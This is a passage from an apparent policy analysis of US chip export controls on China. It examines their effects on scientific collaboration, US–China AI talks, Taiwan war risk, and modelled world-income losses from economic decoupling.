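Scientists in the two countries work together less than they used to, but most of the decline began before the chip controls. The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 373,000 in the 2019–20 academic year to 290,000 in 2021–22, and then more slowly to 266,000 in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education. The pandemic caused much of the first drop, as did the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and frightened many researchers of Chinese origin.

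Cao and colleagues found that American inventors stopped working with Chinese companies after Washington put those companies on the Entity List. US restrictions caused that loss of collaboration, but it was confined to particular companies. The US and China renewed their general agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, 11 days after the US issued new chip rules, but excluded the most sensitive technologies.

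American opinion of China had also hardened before the controls. In Pew Research Center surveys, 47 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China in 2018, 82 per cent in the spring of 2022, and 77 per cent in 2025, after more than two years of chip controls. Few Americans follow chip rules closely, so the polls mostly rule out a large effect on American attitudes. They don't measure how people in China feel about the rules, and polls there are harder to trust because respondents may not speak freely.

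### Talks on AI

The US and Chinese governments have talked more as the controls tightened, which suggests that the controls do not make cooperation on AI safety impossible. In November 2023, a month after the US closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 in China, Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks and restored contacts between their armed forces. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two leaders agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

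No second round followed the Geneva talks for two years, which is consistent with the critics' claim that distrust limits what such meetings achieve. Trump and Xi agreed to try again in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials saw a benefit to American security as well as to safety, because talks can reveal China's advances and weaknesses.

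Negotiators discussed AI alongside trade in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They set the next round for November (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

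An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Nobody knows whether China would have accepted such limits if the US had never restricted chip exports.

Beijing tends to respond to chip controls by restricting mineral exports, and it saves the suspension of talks for disputes about Taiwan. In August 2022 it cut off or suspended eight kinds of contact with Washington, including military calls and climate talks, citing Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of US arms sales to the island. It took no such step after the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 or December 2024.

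### Taiwan

Taiwan is also where a more hostile China would be most dangerous. China claims the island, and American support for Taiwan's government has been a source of conflict since 1949. At the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Xi urged the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan and warned of setbacks in the relationship if it did not, according to AsiaOne. China's published account of the meeting did not mention chip controls.

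One reason for Xi's interest is a package of arms for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion. It was still awaiting a White House review in September, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank. Trump had called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip".

The controls could affect the risk of war because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan. The "silicon shield" argument is that China will not attack a place whose factories it needs. The controls cut China off from TSMC's best chips, so it has less to lose from a war.

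| | US compute | Chinese compute | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls, peace | 100 | 24 | About 4 to 1 |
| Controls, peace | 100 | 4 | 25 to 1 |
| War destroys Taiwan's factories | 10 | 4 | 2.5 to 1 |

Without controls, China loses 20 units of compute in a war, and the American lead narrows only a little. With controls, China loses no compute, and most of the American lead disappears. A leader who believed that AI would decide the balance of power might be tempted to go to war, which is the danger Triolo raised.

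The example leaves out almost everything else that matters in a war. China still buys a huge number of ordinary chips from Taiwan. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that the controls reduced that trade by about a quarter, which would leave about three-quarters of it to lose in a war. China would also face sanctions, a blockade of its own trade and possibly a nuclear-armed opponent. America's reliance on TSMC gives it a stronger reason to defend Taiwan, which should make an attack less attractive, though that reason will weaken as TSMC builds more factories in Arizona.

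China's military behaviour gives little support to the idea that chips drive its decisions. It held six large exercises around Taiwan between August 2022 and December 2025. Beijing blamed them on visits and speeches by politicians, or on foreign support for the island, and none closely followed a major US chip rule. Exercises are poor predictors of an invasion, but they are the best available record of what prompts Beijing to use its armed forces. This evidence suggests that chip dependence has a small effect on the risk of war, and it is unclear whether it raises or lowers that risk.

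### Cause or symptom?

The controls could cause hostility, or both could result from an older rivalry. The Huawei listing, the tariffs of 2018 and China's plans for self-sufficiency all came before the chip controls of October 2022. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the May 2026 summit, Washington imposed sanctions on Chinese refineries over Iranian oil and on satellite companies over help to Iran, and Beijing ordered Chinese firms to ignore some of those sanctions. The two countries therefore have many disputes besides the chip rules.

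The friendly summits of 2026 do not prove that the controls are harmless. Xi's talk of stability in May seemed intended to prolong the truce, gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026). A government that deeply resents the controls could do the same while it builds its own chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the leaders holding hands and hugging in November with the dispute over AI chips unresolved.

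The two explanations are easiest to separate in 2022 to 2024, when chip rules tightened repeatedly while tariffs stayed fairly steady. China answered the chip rules with narrow controls on minerals, yet diplomatic relations improved after late 2023. So the controls did cause some retaliation, but it did not spread to everything else. This is a small sample from one US administration that worked hard to keep talking to China, and a less careful administration might have provoked a worse reaction.

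If the controls were a major cause of hostility, relaxing them should have brought some goodwill. Two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. After Washington licensed the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out. Relations improved in 2026, but the tariff truce explains this at least as well as the looser controls do. However, the controls may already have done their damage, and Beijing may no longer believe American offers after so many reversals.

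The next few months could provide better evidence. The main suspensions end on 10 January 2027, the suspension of the minerals ban on 27 January and the grace period for overseas data centres on 17 February. If China renewed its tariff suspension but let the minerals ban return, and gave the data-centre rule as its reason, that would be strong evidence that chip controls cause retaliation even when relations are good. If China also stopped the AI talks over the rule, that would be the first clear case supporting the critics' broader claim.

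A new round of tariffs would spoil the comparison. US courts struck down many of Trump's tariffs, and China's tariff commission has noted that Washington intends to replace them under another law. The commission said it would adjust its countermeasures in response, according to AsiaOne. If the new tariffs and the end of the grace period come within weeks of each other, Beijing could cite either as the reason for whatever it does next.

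## What separation costs the world economy and living standards

Splitting the world economy into an American and a Chinese bloc would cut world income by roughly 5 to 7 per cent in the worst cases economists have modelled. In those cases the blocs stop trading cars, clothes and food as well as chips, a far wider separation than the chip controls have caused. The controls on their own probably cost less than 0.1 per cent of world income.

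Both figures are real income losses, meaning that people can buy less than they could without the restriction. Economists estimate these losses with models because nobody can observe a world without the restriction. In the main models, the losses come from people paying more for things they used to import, from ideas spreading more slowly, or from both.

### Paying more for home goods

When imports become harder to get, people buy more from producers in their own country, who usually charge more or make something less suitable. The size of that shift is a clue to the size of the loss. In 2012 the economists Costas Arkolakis, Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare showed that several standard trade models lead to the same short formula, which Góes and Bekkers (2022), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, summarise before building a larger model of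 their own:

New real income ÷ old real income = (new home share ÷ old home share)^(−1 ÷ trade elasticity)

The home share is the share of a country's spending that goes on home goods, and the trade elasticity again reflects how readily buyers switch suppliers. Suppose trade barriers raise the home share from 75 to 80 per cent and the elasticity is 4:

(80 ÷ 75)^(−1/4) = 0.984

Real income falls by 1.6 per cent, or $800 a year for a household that spends $50,000. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any country. The loss would be 0.8 per cent with an elasticity of 8, because home goods would then be closer substitutes for the lost imports, and 3.2 per cent with an elasticity of 2.

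### The slower spread of ideas

The formula assumes that a country's technology stays the same when it trades less. But when a factory imports a better machine, its engineers learn from it and may copy or improve the design. A country that loses such imports may therefore grow more slowly for years.

Even a tiny change in growth adds up. Suppose two countries start equally rich, but one grows by 2 per cent a year and the other by 1.9 per cent. After about 16 years, the loss from slower growth exceeds the 1.6 per cent trade loss. After 20 years, the slower country is about 2 per cent poorer than the other, and it stays that far behind even if its growth then rises to 2 per cent.

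A serious split could plausibly slow productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021), estimates that research done abroad added 0.4 to 0.5 points a year to productivity growth in the leading technological economies between 2000 and 2013. Losing a fifth to a quarter of that would slow growth by 0.1 points. The estimate involved some judgement, because China's raw research spending implied that other countries had learned an implausible amount from China, so the researchers scaled the Chinese figures down to match the country's patents.

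Political tensions may also reduce the flow of ideas between countries before they reduce trade in goods. The October 2025 version of *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* found that technology flows between countries are far more sensitive to political distance than trade in goods is, and that this sensitivity has increased since 2017.

### What a technology split would cost

Cerdeiro and colleagues modelled six scenarios in which governments raise trade barriers until almost no high-tech goods pass between rival powers. They count electronics, machinery and transport equipment as high-tech, so the scenarios nearly stop trade in cars as well as chips. The rivals are either China and the United States, China and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), or China, the United States and Germany. Other countries can keep trading with every side in three of the scenarios, but must each join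 the power they trade with most in the other three.

Many economies lose around 5 per cent of their output from technology decoupling, and China usually loses most. Helge Berger, who led the IMF's work on China, put the loss at about ten times the cost of the earlier trade war's tariffs, according to Caixin's *IMF’s Berger Warns China Tech Decoupling Would Hurt Global Economy* (2021).

For countries outside the dispute, the outcome depends on whether they have to take sides. The next table shows only the effect of a split between China and the United States that comes from using workers and capital less efficiently, as each country makes more of what it used to import.

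| Country | Others trade freely with both | Others must choose a side |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.6% | −1.4% |
| United States | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| Malaysia | +0.4% | −1.5% |
| South Korea | +0.1% | −2.0% |
| Germany | 0.0% | −3.3% |
| Mexico | +0.4% | +0.8% |

Malaysia gains a little by selling to both sides and loses much more if it cannot. Mexico gains either way because it sells mostly to the United States and would face less Chinese competition there.

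The 5 per cent figure also depends on the harsh assumption that the rival powers stop learning from each other completely for eight years. The chip controls mainly restrict hardware, so they are far less severe than that. But the model leaves out foreign investment and the cost of incompatible technical standards, which could make a split harder to reverse.

*Impact of Technological Decoupling between the United States and China* (Jinji and Ozawa, 2024), from Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), estimates a much smaller loss from a milder separation. In its model, the two countries raise the cost of trading security-sensitive goods with each other by 20 per cent, which cuts that trade by about 60 per cent. They also cut their openness to each other's technology by 80 per cent. Using 2016 data for 89 countries, the model puts the welfare loss at 0.41 per cent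 each for the United States and China and 0.11 per cent for the world. The trade restriction alone lowers world welfare by 0.04 per cent.

Export controls do far more economic damage when they apply to every country. When Jinji and Ozawa simulate restricting American exports of the same goods to all countries, the United States loses 0.61 per cent, eight times its loss from the trade restriction between the United States and China. Canada loses almost as much, and China is practically unaffected. If that is right, requiring licences for chip exports to every country is a costly way to keep chips from China, unless the government approves most other sales quickly.

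### What a full split would cost

The largest estimates are for a near-complete end to trade between blocs. Góes and Bekkers sorted countries into two blocs by how they voted at the United Nations. The Western bloc included the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Latin America, while the Eastern bloc included China, India, Russia and much of South-East Asia. In their model, they raised the cost of trade between the blocs until that trade fell by 98 per cent. By 2040 the Western regions were 1 to 8 per cent poorer than they would otherwise have been, and the Eastern regions were 8 to 12 per cent poorer.

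The IMF (2023) warned that greater trade restrictions could cut world output by up to 7 per cent in the long run, or about $7.4 trillion. Jaya reports in *Geoeconomic Fragmentation To Cut Off Upto 7% Of Global GDP* that the fund's staff thought some countries could lose up to 12 per cent of their output if technological decoupling were added to the trade restrictions.

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meetings, has published two newer estimates. *Economic Costs of Fragmentation Could Eclipse Those of 2008 Financial Crisis* (2025) put the worst-case cost at $5.7 trillion, about 5 per cent of world output. *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) raised it to $6.9 trillion, or 6.4 per cent. The increase reflects new assumptions about tariffs, countermeasures and services, rather than a further $1.2 trillion lost between the two reports.

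Restrictions on data flows can also divide the world economy. In 2025, the OECD and the World Trade Organization (WTO) estimated that output would fall by 4.5 per cent if every country stopped data from crossing its borders (WTO, *World Trade Report 2025*). Removing all rules on data flows would also reduce output, by nearly 1 per cent, because people would trust foreign companies less.

| Estimate | What the scenario separates | Income loss |
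|---|---|---|
| Jinji and Ozawa | Most US–China trade in sensitive goods, and most technology transfer | World 0.11% |
| Góes and Bekkers, electronics only | Nearly all electronics trade between two blocs | 0.4–1.9%, depending on region |
| WTO and OECD | All data flows between countries | World 4.5% |
| Cerdeiro and colleagues | Nearly all high-tech trade between rival powers | About 5% for many economies |
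| World Economic Forum | All economic ties between East and West | World up to 6.4% |
| IMF | Severe trade restrictions worldwide | World up to 7% |
| Góes and Bekkers, full split | Nearly all trade between two blocs | West 1–8%, East 8–12% |

The large estimates are less independent than they appear, because they assume similar blocs and barriers and come from models that use the same kind of trade data. Their agreement shows that a full split would be very expensive under standard assumptions, but it is not evidence that a full split is likely.

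### What the separation so far has cost

The United States and China have partly decoupled over several years, but the damage is hard to find in trade data. American imports from China fell by about 40 per cent relative to American output between 2015 and 2023, yet world trade held up because both countries traded more with other countries.

*Playing with Blocs*, an IMF working paper by Bonadio, Huo and colleagues (2025), uses trade flows to estimate how the cost of trading changed between each pair of countries. Costs rose between blocs but fell within them. In the paper's model of 66 countries, these changes raised real income in the median country by 0.4 to 0.6 per cent, and 51 of the 66 gained.

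Bonadio and colleagues provide good evidence that the world had not suffered a large trade loss by 2023, but they do not show that decoupling makes people richer. They compare trade costs in 2023 with those in 2015, not with what those costs would have been in 2023 without the dispute. If trade within blocs became cheaper for other reasons, such as better ports or online sales, those improvements produced the gain and the dispute still caused a loss. The model also leaves out the spread of ideas and the savings from large-scale production, and the data end before the tariffs of 2025.

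The World Economic Forum covers the later period and estimates that existing policies cost the world $213 billion to $307 billion a year. Its worst case implies world output of about $108 trillion, so the current cost is 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of world output. It also estimates that real wages in the United States are 0.33 per cent lower for low-skilled workers and 0.66 per cent lower for high-skilled ones. For a worker who earns $60,000, a loss of 0.5 per cent is $300 a year. Chip rules cannot account for most of these losses, because the estimates cover tariffs, countermeasures and restrictions on services across many countries, including disputes between the United States and its allies.

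### Why poorer countries could lose most

Today's trade conflicts seem to hurt rich countries more than poor ones. Current policies reduce growth by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in the West but by only about 0.1 points in the East and in neutral countries, according to research reported in Daily Excelsior's *Trade and Financial fragmentation spreads beyond rivals as costs mount*. A complete split would reverse this pattern, with neutral countries, most of them poorer, losing 10.7 per cent of their output, against 6.4 per cent for the world.

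One reason is that poorer countries rely more on foreign money. Their own financial markets are small, so building a road or power station often requires foreign lenders, who would charge more or stay away in a divided world.

The other reason is that technology spreads through trade. In the model of Góes and Bekkers, India loses only 1 to 2 per cent when this spread is left out, because it is a large country that already buys mostly from itself. The loss rises to 7 to 10 per cent when Indian producers also learn from the parts and machines they import. Russia has less to learn from the richest countries than India does, and its loss hardly changes when the model includes the spread of ideas.

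Latin America follows the same pattern. When Góes and Bekkers moved it in their model from the Western bloc to the Eastern one, which has poorer and less productive suppliers, its losses at least doubled. Almost all of the extra loss came from slower learning.

These results depend on how much poor countries learn from imports. Góes and Bekkers set the strength of that effect so that their model would reproduce each region's economic growth from 2004 to 2019. The model accounts for a growing workforce and more capital, but poor countries also caught up in those years through better schools, health care and government. If the estimated effect of imports includes some of that progress, the model overstates what a country would lose without them.

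Góes and Bekkers also left out the possibility that some countries stay neutral. In 2022 more than half of world trade involved a country aligned with neither side, according to *Cold War II?* (2023), a speech by Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's deputy head. Such countries can buy from one bloc and sell to the other. A Vietnamese or Mexican factory may even gain from the dispute, as long as neither Washington nor Beijing forces its government to choose a side.

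### Two factories instead of one

Separate chip industries would need separate factories. CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling* cites an estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group that making each region's chip supply fully self-sufficient would take at least $1 trillion of upfront investment and another $45 billion to $125 billion a year in running costs. Chip prices would rise by 35 to 65 per cent.

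Spread over ten years, the initial $1 trillion adds $100 billion a year, bringing the annual total to between $145 billion and $225 billion. That is 0.13 to 0.21 per cent of world output, which is large for one industry but small compared with the worst cases. The association represents American chip companies, which profit from open trade, and its estimate assumes fully self-sufficient regions, which nobody is trying to build. China's public spending on chips since 2014 equals about 15 per cent of the initial $1 trillion.

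The effect of higher chip prices on shoppers depends on how much of a product's price is chips. If an $800 phone contains $150 worth of chips and chip prices rise by 50 per cent, the phone would cost $75 more, an increase of 9 per cent. A $35,000 car with $1,000 worth of chips would cost $500 more, or 1.4 per cent. Both examples use invented prices and assume that manufacturers pass on the whole increase.

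Extra factories also offer some protection against chip shortages like those that stalled car and computer production for much of 2021. If Beijing subsidises more factories for older chips than China needs, foreign buyers may pay less for those chips.

### How much of the loss belongs to the chip controls

None of the scenarios matches the chip controls. The closest is the electronics-only split, for which Góes and Bekkers estimate losses of 0.4 to 1.9 per cent. But that scenario stops trade in televisions, phones and ordinary computers, and cuts India off from American electronics. Apple can still sell iPhones in Shanghai despite the controls, and Nvidia can sell chips in Mumbai under lighter rules.

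A version of the welfare formula for many industries gives a better sense of scale. In that version, each industry counts only in proportion to its share of spending. Suppose AI chips make up 0.2 per cent of spending in China, the controls raise the Chinese-made share of them from 20 to 60 per cent, and the elasticity is only 2 because good substitutes are scarce:

(60 ÷ 20)^(−0.002 ÷ 2) = 0.9989

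In this calculation, which uses invented inputs, China loses 0.11 per cent of its income. That is roughly 0.02 per cent of world income, since China produces about a sixth of world output. The assumed spending share is close to the one implied by the $50 billion Chinese market that Jensen Huang has described.

Nvidia's accounts imply that the H20 rule threatened up to $23 billion a year of the company's gross profit, which is also about 0.02 per cent of world output. Chinese customers also lost, because the chips were worth more to them than they would have paid. Sales to other buyers have since offset part of the loss.

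The value of lost trade may understate the harm from export controls. Patro and Santacreu (2026), in *Geopolitical Distance and Targeted Trade*, found that the controls formally cover many products but fall mainly on high-technology goods and on large, valuable trade flows. Losing a billion dollars' worth of AI chips probably does more damage than losing the same value of shoes, because the chips raise productivity in many other businesses.

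Allowing for that, a fair range for the direct cost is 0.02 to 0.1 per cent of world income, or about $20 billion to $110 billion a year. The top of the range is close to Jinji and Ozawa's estimate of 0.11 per cent, which covers restrictions on technology transfer and on many more goods in both directions. The lower half is more likely, because the World Economic Forum puts the cost of all current measures, including tariffs, at less than 0.3 per cent.

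The loss could be larger if the controls slow innovation. Ma, Wang and Zhu, in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, modelled the American controls on China and found that they reduce technological progress in both countries. China learns less from abroad, and American companies do less research because their market is smaller. If the controls lowered the world's growth by just 0.01 percentage points a year, too little to detect in actual growth figures, income would be 0.2 per cent lower after 20 years, twice the highest estimate of the direct loss.

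The controls might also cost something by making a wider split more likely:

Expected cost of escalation = added chance of a split × loss if it happens

| Added chance of a full split | Expected loss, share of world income | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.006% | $7 billion |
| 1 percentage point | 0.064% | $69 billion |
| 5 percentage points | 0.32% | $345 billion |

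The table uses the 6.4 per cent loss, and the chances in it are guesses. China's narrow response to the chip rules of 2022 to 2024 suggests a low chance, but its worldwide rare-earth rules of October 2025 suggest a higher one.

If the controls raise the chance of a full split by 1 percentage point, the expected cost of escalation is about as large as the direct cost. A split confined to electronics is more likely and would do less damage. If the controls make one 10 points more likely and it would cost 1 per cent of world income, that adds another 0.1 per cent. The direct and expected costs then total 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of world income, or 3 to 4 per cent of the worst-case loss. If the controls instead raise the chance of a full split by 5 points, the total is about half a per cent of world income, or 8 per cent of the worst case.

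More than half of the total cost comes from events that have not happened. The direct cost falls mainly on China and a few American companies. An escalation would spread the cost to everyone, including countries that had no part in the dispute. These sums leave out any gain in security.

### Who gets the benefits of AI

AI could make access to chips much more important for living standards than it is in standard trade models, which treat a chip like any other product. WTO economists estimate that AI could raise world output by 12 to 13 per cent by 2040, compared with a world without further AI advances. How much poor countries benefit depends heavily on what they do to catch up.

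| Scenario | High-income countries | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer countries do not catch up | +14% | +11% | +8% |
| Poorer countries close half the gap in digital infrastructure | +12% | +12% | +11% |
| They also adopt AI widely and become better at using it | Little changed | +14% | +15% |

In *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues explain why rich countries gain slightly less when others catch up. In the catch-up scenarios, the most useful AI tools are simpler ones that help low- and medium-skilled workers, while rich countries employ more high-skilled workers.

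The WTO did not model the chip controls, which are not the main reason poor countries might fall behind. Only about one person in five in low-income countries uses the internet. Many of these countries also tax imported computers, and some have reserved the right under WTO rules to charge tariffs of up to 45 per cent on goods used for AI. The five countries that the American rule of November 2026 singles out for extra licensing are all richer than the poorest group.

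The WTO also counted nearly 500 quotas, bans and licensing rules on AI-related goods in 2024. These rules most often cover chemicals that can also be used in explosives, so the total can be misleading. But it has risen sharply since 2012, and export restrictions make up a larger share of these rules than of rules on other goods.

Even a short delay in getting AI would cost more than the direct trade effects. If AI raises a poor country's income by 8 per cent over 15 years, the gain averages about half a per cent a year. A country that always got the technology six months late would be about a quarter of a per cent poorer throughout, which is more than twice the top of the range for the controls' direct cost to the world. The controls could cause such a delay if licences held up data centres or if Chinese companies bid up the price of computing elsewhere, though expensive electricity or a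 lack of trained staff could easily cause a longer one.

Cheap Chinese models reduce the loss. A hospital in Nairobi can download one for free, adapt it to Swahili and run it on rented chips instead of paying an American company for every question. If the American service would cost $10,000 a year and renting the chips costs $3,000, the hospital saves $7,000 a year. For many tasks, a model half a year behind the frontier is good enough.

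The controls did little to bring this about, and if they delay new Chinese models, users in poor countries will wait longer for improvements. Running a free model also requires hardware. Kate Kallot, who founded the AI company Amini, writes in the WTO report that Africa has less than 2 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity.

Downloaded models also protect users from losing access because of a foreign government's decision. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 cut off users abroad, but no government can withdraw a model that is already running on a user's own computer, such as one in a hospital.
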